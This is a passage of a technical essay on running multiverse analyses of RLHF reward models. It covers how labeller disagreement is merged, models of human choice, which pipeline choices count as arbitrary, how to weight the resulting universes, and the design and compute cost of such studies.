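This measure treats a person as consistent if they give similar ratings to all the prompts in a theme, although Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to very harmful. Suppose one rater gives 90 to three prompts about child safety and 20 to three about privacy, regardless of how serious each request is. Another gives 20, 55 and 90 to the mild, moderate and severe requests in each theme. The first rater's inconsistency is 0 and the second's is 1.25, even though the second has rated the prompts more carefully.

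This could help explain why people with low inconsistency gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased toward leniency, but some of these raters may have noticed that many prompts on alarming topics were fairly harmless. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters could make a model stricter by removing the people who noticed this.

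Asking people to rate the same item twice is a better test, because any change in the rating must come from the person or the situation. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add 250 dollars to a labelling budget of 5,000 dollars. Screening people in advance could not easily replace this test, since demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. However, repeating items would not detect labellers who consistently interpret an instruction differently from each other. Two labellers could pass every time even if one thinks "helpful" means informative and the other thinks it means emotionally supportive.

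### How to merge disagreement

When people label the same response differently, developers have to decide how to handle the disagreement. In Ali and colleagues' data, people who rated the same response gave different ratings about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers trained models on the same toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling these disagreements.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after training |
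|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Use the average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The best and worst options differ by 0.203, almost six times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data may also explain some of the difference. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping one rating per response removes about two thirds of the ratings, and keeping only unanimous ones removes most of the rest. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

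A larger fall in toxicity does not mean that a model matches its labellers' values more closely. Ali and colleagues also varied one choice at a time, starting from five-point ratings with every rating kept, so their study cannot show whether the scale matters more under majority voting, or whether the difference between women's and men's ratings disappears under other settings. A multiverse analysis would include those combinations.

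A pooled Bradley-Terry model averages over groups even when each person labels different pairs and no disagreement is visible. Suppose people ask a chatbot about a risky hobby, and it can give a direct answer or a cautious one. For group A, the direct answer is worth 1 point more, so 73 per cent of its members choose it. For group B, it is worth 3 points less, and 5 per cent choose it. If group A supplies 60 per cent of the labels, the share that favours the direct answer is

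0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.46

A reward model that fits this share scores the direct answer 0.17 lower than the cautious one. The two scores are almost equal, although neither group considers the answers almost equally good. The table shows how the result depends on the mix of labellers and the merging method. Positive numbers favour the direct answer.

| Method | 60% from group A | 70% from group A |
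|---|---|---|
| Train on all labels together | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Take a majority vote of many people on each pair | Cautious answer always wins | Direct answer always wins |
| Learn each group's scores and average them by size | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Keep separate scores | A: +1, B: −3 | A: +1, B: −3 |

Recruiting slightly more people from group A reverses the pooled result, and majority voting then records a 53 to 47 split as a unanimous preference. Averaging the groups' scores still favours the cautious answer, because group B has a larger gap between its scores for the two answers. That is fair only if a one-point difference means the same strength of preference in both groups. Group B's larger gap may mean that its members care more about the answer, or only that they agree with one another more.

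A distributional reward model is meant to preserve this information by predicting a range of scores instead of one. In the example with 60 per cent from group A, it could predict an average gap of −0.6 with a standard deviation of about 2, which distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets in which people disagreed to compare several models, including a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of labellers who chose each response, the same model trained on majority votes, and a model that predicts an average and a standard deviation.

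Comparisons alone cannot fully determine such a distribution. If the scores of two responses follow independent bell curves with averages r1 and r2 and standard deviations s1 and s2, the probability that the first scores higher depends only on

(r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)

Doubling all four numbers leaves this unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether the average gap is large with much disagreement or small with little disagreement. A bell curve also describes two opposed groups poorly, because it puts most people near an average view that perhaps nobody holds.

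A personalised reward model instead learns a different score for each person or group. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to individual raters. This held across models and methods, though the predictions remained far from perfect. The approach needs enough labels from each person and a way to identify a new user's preferences. It also assumes that people's preferences are stable, so it could reproduce the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Researchers call differences between labellers that the data do not record "hidden context", and neither approach can recover all of it from anonymous comparisons.

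### Which model of human choice to assume

Even with perfect labels, a reward model needs an assumption about how people's preferences produce their choices. When a task has several steps, developers usually assume that people compare the sum of the rewards in two segments of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. If chance plays no part in the task,

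regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the segment + value of the final position)

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there. The probability of preferring segment 1 is then σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1).

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal six steps away. One segment takes two steps toward the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first segment ends four steps from the goal, a position worth −4, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The second ends eight steps from the goal, a position worth −8, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first segment.

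Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned from it led to policies that better served the intended goals. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret always determine which policies are best, while preferences based on summed reward sometimes do not. For example, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 leaves every summed-reward comparison between segments of equal length unchanged, but the best policy then avoids the goal to keep collecting reward.

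For most chatbot data, the two models make the same predictions. Knox and colleagues show that this happens when both segments start from the same position and end the task, and no chance is involved. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation then ends. If it continues, the models can differ. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but may improve the rest of the exchange. The choice of model therefore matters more for long conversations and for agents that act over many steps.

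To judge some responses, labellers must guess what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. What developers tell labellers about a system is therefore another pipeline choice that can affect the preference data.

### How far a wrong model can distort the reward

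Theoretical results differ on how much an error in the model of human choice matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that when a method infers a reward from someone's actions, very mild errors in that model can lead to very large mistakes in the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large mistakes, but also identified reasonable conditions under which the mistake grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The large mistakes are worst cases, so they do not show what usually happens with real labellers.

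Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that using the wrong model of a person's behaviour can impair the inferred reward far more than differences between types of irrationality do. For example, a short-sighted person might walk toward a small nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant reward is worth little to them.

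*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person had. If someone buys peanuts because the shop has nothing better, an observer who thinks the shop stocks everything will overestimate how much they like peanuts. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the options the observer thinks they had, and the observer learns the opposite of what they want. Preference data record both responses a labeller compared, but a similar mistake could arise when the labeller considers them equally bad and the form does not let them say so.

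Small errors can also grow within the Bradley-Terry model. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies what happens when a model predicts one preference from two others. Suppose people prefer two good responses, A and B, to a bad response, C. Their choices imply a score gap between A and C and another between B and C, and the difference between these gaps predicts whether people prefer A or B.

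If 98 per cent of people prefer B to C, the gap between B and C is 3.9 points. If a reward model estimates that 98.01 per cent prefer A to C, the gap between A and C is also 3.9, and the model predicts an even split between A and B. If the model instead estimates 99.99 per cent, the gap between A and C is 9.2, and it predicts that 99.5 per cent prefer A to B. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96 per cent, but their formula gives 99.5.) The two estimates differ by only about two percentage points, a difference that could come from the seed or the learning rate.

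Comparisons with an obviously bad response therefore give little information about which of two good responses people prefer. Direct comparisons between the good responses help, and rankings of several responses, like those Ouyang and colleagues collected, include them. Majority voting can make the problem worse because it turns moderate preferences into unanimous ones, which puts more pairs in the range where small errors have large effects.

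## Which pipeline choices count as arbitrary?

Seeds, labelling rules, base models and labellers can all change what a reward model scores highly. A multiverse analysis that varied all four and counted every universe equally would treat them as the same kind of choice. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) object to this in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, arguing that a set of universes is informative only if its options are interchangeable, meaning that nobody has grounds to expect one option to answer the question better than another. If some options are worse, their results can obscure those of the better ones.

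Being interchangeable is a stricter standard than being defensible. Short and colleagues give the example of a behavioural task that researchers can score by the proportion of correct answers or by d′, which corrects for a person's tendency to answer yes. Journals publish both scores, so both are defensible, but they measure different things.

### How options can differ

Some options measure the same thing less accurately than others. In a study of technology use and well-being among adolescents, Orben and Przybylski used a questionnaire with 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so about 80 per cent of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. Their multiverse also included more than 15,000 shortened versions with only a few items. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate a reliability of 0.14 for a single item and 0.39 for four. Noise weakens correlations, so universes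 that use the short versions should show a smaller association than those that use the full questionnaire.

Other options answer different questions. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) describes a political science multiverse whose results varied widely. When Auspurg reanalysed it with one clearly defined question, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation.

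Options can also leave very different amounts of data. In a study of social class and generosity, the exclusion rules produced samples of 114 to 300 people, so some universes were much less likely to detect an effect.

A few choices in which one option is better than the rest can leave most universes in a multiverse with at least one worse option. With five such choices of two options each, only 1 of the 32 universes (3 per cent) uses the better option throughout. With three options each, it is 1 in 243 (0.4 per cent).

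### Equivalent, not equivalent or uncertain

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices into three types.

| Type | What researchers know | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E (equivalent) | The options should measure the same effect about equally well | Put them in one multiverse |
| N (not equivalent) | Some options are better than others | Leave out the worse ones, or analyse them separately |
| U (uncertain) | They cannot tell whether the options are equivalent, or they suspect a difference but not which option is better | Explore each option separately |

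They illustrate the types with artificial data on 300 people, in which inflammation raises depression with a true effect of 0.20 on a standardised scale. Four blood markers measure inflammation, one of them badly, and a few extreme values simulate laboratory errors. An indiscriminate analysis uses 19 ways to combine the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers. Only 27 per cent of the resulting 1,216 estimates are statistically significant. Their median is 0.01, so anyone who took it as the answer would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

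A second analysis applies the typology. Combining the markers is better than using one, and removing extreme values is better than keeping them, so these choices are type N and the worse options are excluded. The exact cutoff for extreme values hardly affects the sample size, and including the doubtful marker hardly affects the quality of the combined measure, so both choices are type E.

Whether to control for fatigue is type U. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it distorts the result. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because less of their fatigue comes from inflammation and more from depression. But if inflammation causes depression partly by causing fatigue, researchers who want the direct effect have to control for it. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore run two multiverses of six universes each. When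 they don't control for fatigue, which is the correct choice for these data, the estimates range from 0.14 to 0.16, about what one would expect from imperfect markers. When they do control for it, the estimates range from −0.04 to 0.01.

The demonstration favours the typology because its designers knew which causal model was true. A researcher with real data would have two contradictory answers, but also a clear idea of what they depend on. The large multiverse contained the same information, since its specification curve showed mostly negative estimates when fatigue was included and mostly positive ones when it was not. It would therefore be a mistake to summarise all 1,216 estimates by their median.

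A joint test of the whole curve has the same weakness. The specr package's developers long left this test out because they considered it futile when the options are not truly arbitrary, but they added it after frequent requests from users.

### Seeds, faulty rules and base models

The random seed is the clearest type E choice in value learning. Nobody can say in advance that seed 7 will capture people's preferences better than seed 8. The results can still differ a lot, as BERT's gender associations did between seeds. Equivalence concerns what researchers can expect before training, so they should not drop a seed because its result looks odd.

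Short and colleagues also describe an empirical test of equivalence, which accepts pipelines only if their results on a chosen criterion are similar enough. If that criterion were the learned values under study, the multiverse would look robust only because researchers had removed the pipelines that produced different values. Researchers therefore need a different criterion, such as accuracy on held-out comparisons. Del Giudice and Gangestad took the same precaution when they judged the doubtful blood marker by its correlations with the other markers and related variables, not by its link with depression.

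A labelling rule that developers know is faulty is type N. Suppose a form records every skipped pair as a win for the response on the left, and labellers skip a fifth of the pairs. If 73 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, and each appears on the left half the time, A's recorded share of wins is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.0 to 0.77. The rule makes every preference look weaker than it is, so developers should correct it instead of averaging over it. A universe with the faulty rule is useful only for estimating how much the fault affected models already trained.

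New evidence can change a choice's type. In the *RewardBench 2* grid, the highest learning rate gave the worst score for every number of epochs. Including that rate was reasonable before the experiment, but anyone using the same base model and data now has a reason to leave it out.

The base model is type U. Reward models built on Llama differed from those built on Gemma in the same direction with several datasets, so these base models do not seem to be interchangeable. In *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 211 samples from psychology replication projects. To make sure their choices were arbitrary, they varied only those that left the variables of interest, the covariates and the statistical model unchanged. The effect of any given choice, by contrast with that of the base model, was inconsistent from sample to sample, as one would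 expect of interchangeable options.

But a consistent difference does not show which base model is better. To help settle that, researchers could find prompts on which the two reward models disagree, collect new judgements from the same labellers, and see which reward model predicts them better. Until then, under the typology, researchers should report the results for each base model separately.

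### Why the choice of labellers is different

The choice of labellers decides whose values the system learns, so it needs a moral or political justification. Suppose group A prefers direct answers and group B prefers cautious ones, and a reward model trained on either group's judgements predicts that group perfectly. The groups are not equivalent, because they teach different values. Neither is a worse option in the way a faulty rule is, because neither group is mistaken about what it prefers. An experiment could not resolve the choice either, because more data would only confirm that the groups disagree.

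Choosing between groups of labellers is closest to the case in the typology where two analyses answer different questions, such as "What does group A approve of?" and "What does group B approve of?" Del Giudice and Gangestad assume that researchers know which question they want to answer and can set the other aside. But people disagree about which of these questions the developer should ask.

Some decisions about labellers are technical. Once a developer has made the moral choice to follow the preferences of American adults, two panels drawn at random in the same way are interchangeable, and a panel that leaves out everyone over 65 is a faulty sample. A technical choice can become a moral one if developers make it for its effect on values, for example by picking Llama because they want a reward model that favours freedom.

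### Should a multiverse include moral choices?

One reason to include different groups of labellers is that a developer may hire whoever is available and could easily have hired others. Rohrer and colleagues accept universes that answer different questions when the aim is to criticise a study, as long as researchers might plausibly have tried them. Leaving this choice out can also make the results look more robust than they are, because reward models trained on one group's labels may agree closely across many seeds and learning rates and still differ from models trained on another group's labels.

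Including labellers also lets analysts compare moral and technical choices. If changing the base model shifts the learned values more than changing the labellers does, a developer could choose labellers carefully and still get values that depend mostly on the base model.

The main argument against including the choice of annotator panel is that readers tend to treat the spread of results as uncertainty about one right answer, and the average as the best estimate of it. Neither interpretation makes sense when two groups want different things. An average of their values is a compromise that depends on how many panels from each group the researchers happened to list. Calling the choice arbitrary also suggests that researchers don't have to justify it.

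Researchers could make technical choices look unimportant by including moral choices, such as who labels the data, in the same analysis. Suppose technical choices and the choice of labellers each contribute a variance of 0.01 to a score, so technical choices account for half of the total variance. Adding panels of labellers with extreme views might raise the labellers' contribution to 0.04. Technical choices would then account for only a fifth of the total, although their contribution would still be 0.01.

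These arguments count against pooling the results, but researchers can still train reward models on the judgements of several groups and report each group's results separately.

### Universes are not equally plausible

Averaging also causes problems with technical choices. Suppose researchers measure how often a reward model scores a candid answer above a tactful one. The share is 0.57 with one base model and 0.35 with another, for a mean of 0.46. They then add a slightly updated version of the first base model, which also gives 0.57. The mean rises to (0.57 + 0.57 + 0.35) / 3, or about 0.50, although the near-copy adds no new information. A second near-copy would raise it to 0.515, and the summary would change from "usually prefers tact" to "usually prefers candour".

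The simple mean treats all universes as equally plausible. In *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021) call reading frequency as likelihood an "illusion of probability" and recommend treating each result as a possibility. In the example, a reasonable developer could get either 0.57 or 0.35, no matter how many universes produce each number. Near-copies do not change the range of results, so reporting the range solves the problem they cause. But a single bad universe can widen the range, which makes it even more important to exclude inferior options.

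Another solution is to weight the universes. If each family of base models gets half the weight, and near-copies share their family's half, the mean returns to 0.46. But someone who considers the first family three times as plausible as the second would get 0.75 × 0.57 + 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.515. Hall and colleagues knew of no multiverse analysis that had tried to weight universes by their merits. Young and Cumberworth (2025), in *Weighting the Multiverse*, compared several weighting methods on data about air pollution near schools and student learning, and recommend equal weights as a transparent default. With equal weights, however, near-copies still distort the result.

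### Drawing separate sets

Simonsohn and colleagues partly address the problem of near-copies by excluding redundant specifications. This works when the redundancy is obvious, but it is harder to say how much pretraining data two base models must share before one is redundant.

They also expect competent researchers to disagree about which specifications are valid, and suggest that each side define its own set and publish the resulting curve. If the sets largely overlap, the researchers probably reached different conclusions because each had reported only a few results, but if the overlap is small, the disagreement is about theory or method.

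In research on adolescents and technology, Orben and Przybylski concluded from their specification curve that any association between technology use and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues made different choices with the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. The two curves help readers see which choices the conclusions depend on, but they have not settled the dispute. Separate sets of options therefore answer the objection that nobody can define the one correct multiverse, but they do not protect against inferior options that a researcher wrongly believes to be sound.

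### Criticism instead of estimation

Rohrer and colleagues question whether a multiverse should produce an estimate at all. They describe the reanalysis of the fertility study, in which Gelman helped introduce the method, as a critique showing that the original team could have reached other conclusions. They also value the method for teaching, because students who build a multiverse have to notice and carry out each decision themselves.

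This approach avoids the weighting problem. If a developer announces that users prefer candour to tact, one reasonable universe with the opposite result is enough to show that the finding depends on how the developer built the reward model. Inferior options are also less of a problem, because critics only have to show that a competent team might have chosen them. However, a critique cannot establish how large an effect is.

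Rohrer and colleagues also doubt that the typology can settle what belongs in a multiverse. They expect uncertain choices to be common and say that, in the worst case, researchers might call options equivalent only when that supports their conclusion. In a blog post about the paper, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) warns against using a multiverse to put off hard decisions. For example, a developer could run the analysis with every panel of labellers, publish the average and never say whose values the system should follow.

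### One multiverse for each moral position

Running a separate multiverse for each group of labellers prevents this kind of averaging. Suppose the shares of 0.57 and 0.35 in the example were each averages over two panels.

| | First base model | Second base model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Panel B | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The overall mean of 0.46 describes neither panel. A developer who has chosen to follow panel A can look at its row, where changing the base model lowers the share from 0.70 to 0.48. That is close to the 0.44 that panel B's judgements produce with the first base model, so a technical choice could undo most of the effect of choosing panel A. Reporting the panels separately requires no extra training, because both approaches need the same four models.

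This answers the objection to mixing moral positions, but it does not help the developer decide which panel to follow. The weighting problem also remains within each row, because adding a near-copy of the first base model would still raise the average. The number of analyses grows quickly too, since three moral choices with two options each would require eight separate multiverses.

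## How would one run a multiverse analysis of a reward model?

No published study appears to have varied a reward model's data, base model and training in combination and then measured the values the model learned, although four come close.

| Study | What varied | Models | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Base model, source and number of comparisons | 15 reward models | Values (agency and communion) |
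| *RewardBench 2* | Base model, data, learning rate, epochs | About 120 reward models | Accuracy |
| Murthy and colleagues | Base model, feedback data, training method | 8 policies | Values (honesty and kindness) |
| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | Base model, sequence of training methods, mix of opinions in the data | 495 policies | Values (agreement with one of two groups) |

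The last and largest of these used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The researchers varied the share of training answers that matched one group from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10. They fine-tuned three base models on these answers, then trained some of the resulting models further with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers by the same policy), or both in either order. On questions covered by the training data, the policies exaggerated the imbalance in that data. The amount of exaggeration depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the base model.

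On other questions, the policies' leaning changed mainly as the mix moved from 30 to 70 per cent, so a multiverse that included only 80 and 90 per cent would make the mix look unimportant.

Policies with the same leaning also differed in how easily a prompt could change their answers. The researchers told policies to pick the opposing group's answers. Among policies with no clear leaning after two stages of training, the instruction changed 58 per cent of the relevant answers if the first stage had also left the policy neutral, but only 5 to 7 per cent if the first stage had produced a clear leaning that the second removed. Universes with the same score on one outcome can therefore differ in other ways, so it is worth recording more than one outcome.

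### From a claim to a set of universes

A multiverse analysis of a reward model could follow these steps:

1. State a claim and choose the outcome that will test it. Suppose the claim is that a pipeline produces reward models that favour individual goals over relationships. Researchers can pair every agency word with every communion word and check which scores higher as an answer to each prompt. The outcome is the share of pairs that agency words win minus the share that communion words win. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0.60 means that agency words win 80 per cent of the pairs.
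2. List the choices and their options, give a reason for each option, and publish the list before training. Different moral positions, such as different populations of labellers, get separate multiverses.
3. Remove combinations that cannot work.
4. Decide how accurate a reward model must be to count.
5. Train every remaining universe with several seeds.
6. Measure all the models on the same words and prompts.
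7. Plot the universes as a specification curve, with a bar on each dot for the spread between seeds.
8. Divide the variance among the choices, their combinations and the seeds.

The following design has 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 universes, or 1,080 training runs with five seeds per universe.

| Pipeline choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B |
| Dataset | Two batches of comparisons, from separate labellers drawn from the same population |
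| Filter | Keep every pair, remove pairs with large disagreement, or remove pairs whose average judgement is close to a tie |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry, with or without a margin for strong preferences |
| Fine-tuning method | LoRA or full fine-tuning |
| Learning rate | Low, middle or high within the usual range for the fine-tuning method |

Both batches must record how strong each preference was, because the margin loss uses it. If one batch recorded only the winner, 54 of the 216 combinations would be impossible. The filters also need several judgements of each pair.

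The learning rates are set relative to the fine-tuning method because a rate that suits LoRA may not suit full fine-tuning. Bell and colleagues had the same problem when they compared two optimisers at shared learning rates.

The design leaves out many choices, including the number of epochs, which it fixes at one. Adding a two-epoch option would double the number of universes and triple the compute.

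### Which models are accurate enough to compare?

To keep failed models out of the comparison, researchers can include only universes whose accuracy is close to that of the best one, for example within two percentage points. This rule also belongs in the published plan.

Researchers should test all models on the same unfiltered comparisons. If they also removed disputed pairs from the test set for models trained on filtered data, those models would look more accurate only because their test was easier.

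Datasets from different sources need separate bands. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on the same stage of Tulu scored 74.3 for factual accuracy after training on Tulu's preference data and 62.9 after training on Skywork. Their scores for recognising answers that stay on topic were 71.3 and 93.7, respectively. A band based on either test alone would exclude one of the datasets. It is safer to judge each model against the best one trained on the same data, using held-out comparisons from that data.

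The band also has to be wide enough to allow for chance. With 2,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a band of one point would partly select models that scored well by chance. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that classifiers of similar accuracy could give conflicting predictions on up to about 50 per cent of cases. This figure rose as the band widened, then levelled off. The same may not hold for learned values, so researchers could report the results for bands of one, two and four points.

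They should apply the band to each universe's average over its seeds, because dropping individual runs would remove the seeds that happened to do worst and make training look more reproducible than it is.

Exclusions can also leave gaps in the grid. Suppose the high learning rate fails with full fine-tuning but works with LoRA. That removes 36 universes, and every remaining universe with the high rate uses LoRA. A simple average for that rate would therefore combine its effect with LoRA's. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only universes that match on every other choice, or by fitting a regression that includes both choices.

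### What would 1,080 runs cost?

*RewardBench 2* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 H100 GPU-hours per epoch. At that rate, 1,080 runs would take 69,120 GPU-hours, or 45 days on 64 chips. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $138,000. The whole *RewardBench 2* project, including larger reward models and 17 reinforcement learning runs, used 55,000 GPU-hours.

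The compute required depends heavily on the setup. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning the strength of preferences, training a reward model on the full MultiPref dataset took about 1.5 hours on one H100. At that rate, 1,080 runs would take only 1,620 GPU-hours. Most of the difference probably comes from the amount of data, since *RewardBench 2* used up to about 350,000 comparisons.

Measurement takes comparatively little compute. Running the *RewardBench 2* tests takes about eight minutes for a model of this size, so 1,080 models would need about 144 GPU-hours. Researchers can therefore measure many values, provided they name the main outcome in advance.

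Several designs need fewer training runs. The table assumes 64 GPU-hours per run.

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 216 universes, five seeds | 1,080 | 69,120 | Cost |
| All 216 universes, two seeds | 432 | 27,648 | Less precise comparisons between individual universes |
| Half of the universes, chosen systematically, five seeds | 540 | 34,560 | Mixes some effects with interactions |
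| One sixth of the universes, chosen systematically, five seeds | 180 | 11,520 | Mixes more effects with interactions |
| A random quarter of the universes, five seeds | 270 | 17,280 | Covers combinations unevenly |
| Surrogate | 224 | 14,336 | Assumes that similar universes have similar results |

Average effects can still be estimated well with fewer seeds. Let s be the standard deviation between seeds. With five seeds, each loss appears in 540 runs, so by the rule given earlier, a difference of about 0.12 × s between the two losses would be distinguishable from seed noise. With two seeds, the threshold is still only 0.19 × s. But the threshold for comparing two individual universes rises from 1.3 × s to 2 × s.

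The systematic designs are called fractional factorial designs. Suppose the dataset, the loss and the fine-tuning method each have a default option. A half design keeps the universes in which none or exactly two of the three differ from their defaults. Each option still appears equally often alongside every option of the other choices, but the apparent effect of the loss includes any interaction between the dataset and the fine-tuning method.

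The one-sixth design goes further and pairs each combination of base model and filter with only one of the three learning rates. The apparent effect of the learning rate then includes part of the interaction between base model and filter, so this design is a poor choice if researchers want to study that interaction.

Random sampling is simpler. Simson and colleagues detected their largest effects with a 1 per cent sample, but that sample contained nearly three times as many universes as this entire design. A random quarter of this design would contain 54 universes, about six for each combination of base model and filter.

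A surrogate saves the most runs when choices are continuous. In their study of batch size, Bell and colleagues treated each pairing of architecture and dataset as a separate surface and estimated how similar the surfaces were. In the design above, only the learning rate is continuous, and the other choices produce 72 surfaces. Bell and colleagues' 224 runs would provide about three per surface.

Banerjee and colleagues trained several output layers on one frozen network, which takes little more compute than one training run but leaves out most of the randomness in fine-tuning.

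### Dividing the variance: a worked example

Suppose researchers train reward models from two base models, A and B, with two filters and two seeds. These invented scores are for agency minus communion, with the average of the two seeds in brackets.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.60, 0.64 (0.62) | 0.50, 0.54 (0.52) | 0.57 |
| Base model B | 0.30, 0.34 (0.32) | 0.36, 0.40 (0.38) | 0.35 |
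| Average | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

These scores can be broken down like the fairness scores in the insurance study, except that each run's score also includes an effect from its random seed.

The average for A is 0.11 above the overall average of 0.46, and the average for B is 0.11 below it. The averages for the two filters are only 0.01 above and below it. Adding the effects for A and filter 1 gives 0.46 + 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.58, but the actual average is 0.62, so the interaction is 0.04. The interaction has the same size in the other three cells. The seed moves each run 0.02 from its cell's average. Squaring these four differences gives the variances.

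| Source | Size of effect | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | ±0.11 | 0.0121 | 85.2% |
| Filter | ±0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.7% |
| Interaction | ±0.04 | 0.0016 | 11.3% |
| Seed | ±0.02 | 0.0004 | 2.8% |
| Total | | 0.0142 | 100% |

The choice of filter matters even though its share of the variance is only 0.7 per cent. Switching from filter 1 to filter 2 lowers the score by 0.10 with base model A and raises it by 0.06 with base model B. These effects nearly cancel in the average and appear instead in the interaction between filter and base model. The filter accounts for 86 per cent of the variance within base model A and 69 per cent within B.

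The specification curve could mislead in the same way. Ordered from lowest to highest score, the four universes use filters 1, 2, 2 and 1, so neither filter seems to push the score up or down. Plotting a separate curve for each base model would show that the filter's effect depends on the base model.

With so few runs, some of this could be noise. The standard deviation between seeds, estimated from the pairs of runs, is about 0.028. The filter variance in the table, 0.0001, is the value expected from seed noise alone, so there is no evidence of an average filter effect. The interaction is 16 times as large as expected from noise alone (p = 0.016). The fall in A is also statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the rise in B is not (p = 0.10). More seeds would show whether the filter has opposite effects or mainly affects A.

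Whether these differences matter depends on the claim. All eight runs score above zero, so the pipeline favours agency over communion in every universe. The stronger claim that agency words win at least three quarters of the pairs (a score of at least 0.50) holds only with base model A.

The same pattern can appear in real data. *RewardBench 2* lists the best reward model for each combination of five base models and three training sets (Tulu, Skywork or both). The same calculation on the published scores gives these shares.

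| Test | Base model | Training data | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67% | Less than 0.1% | 33% |
| Staying on topic | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Average of all six tests | 34% | 54% | 12% |

In mathematics, the three datasets have almost identical average scores, between 63.0 and 63.2. Yet replacing the Tulu data with Skywork raised the score of the Qwen-based model from 64.5 to 71.6 and lowered the score of the model based on Tulu's DPO stage from 63.4 to 57.9. Part of this interaction may be noise, since the test has only 183 questions and the table has one model per combination. Three of the five base models are stages of the same Tulu model, which probably reduces the base model's share of the variation. Even so, the ranking of the choices clearly depends on which skill researchers test.

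### What would "no effect" mean?

The hurricane study tested its specification curve by shuffling the names among the storms. For a reward model, one can shuffle more than one thing, and each shuffle tests a different claim.

To test whether the labellers' preferences affect a learned value, researchers could swap the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and retrain the model in every universe. The responses stay the same, but the labels no longer contain information about what people prefer. Any preference for agency in the new models must come from the base model, the rest of the recipe or chance. If the real curve looks like the curves from shuffled labels, researchers have no evidence that the labellers produced the preference for agency.

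With random labels, the best prediction for every pair is 50 per cent, so training pushes the scores toward equality. An outcome that counts only which word scores higher could still be large when the scores barely differ, so researchers should also report the size of the differences relative to the spread of the model's scores.

*RewardBench 2* includes a similar control, a few reward models deliberately trained on flipped preferences. Three scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on a benchmark where guessing gives about 25. The lowest score is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had learned to prefer bad answers. Consistently reversed labels still contain information about people's preferences, so a proper null hypothesis requires swapping the labels at random.

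Shuffling requires a lot of compute. Running 500 shuffles, as in the hurricane study, would take 108,000 training runs and 6.9 million GPU-hours for 216 universes, even with one seed each. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, so that the real result can be the most extreme of 20. Running 19 would still take about 263,000 GPU-hours, or 44,000 with the one-sixth design.

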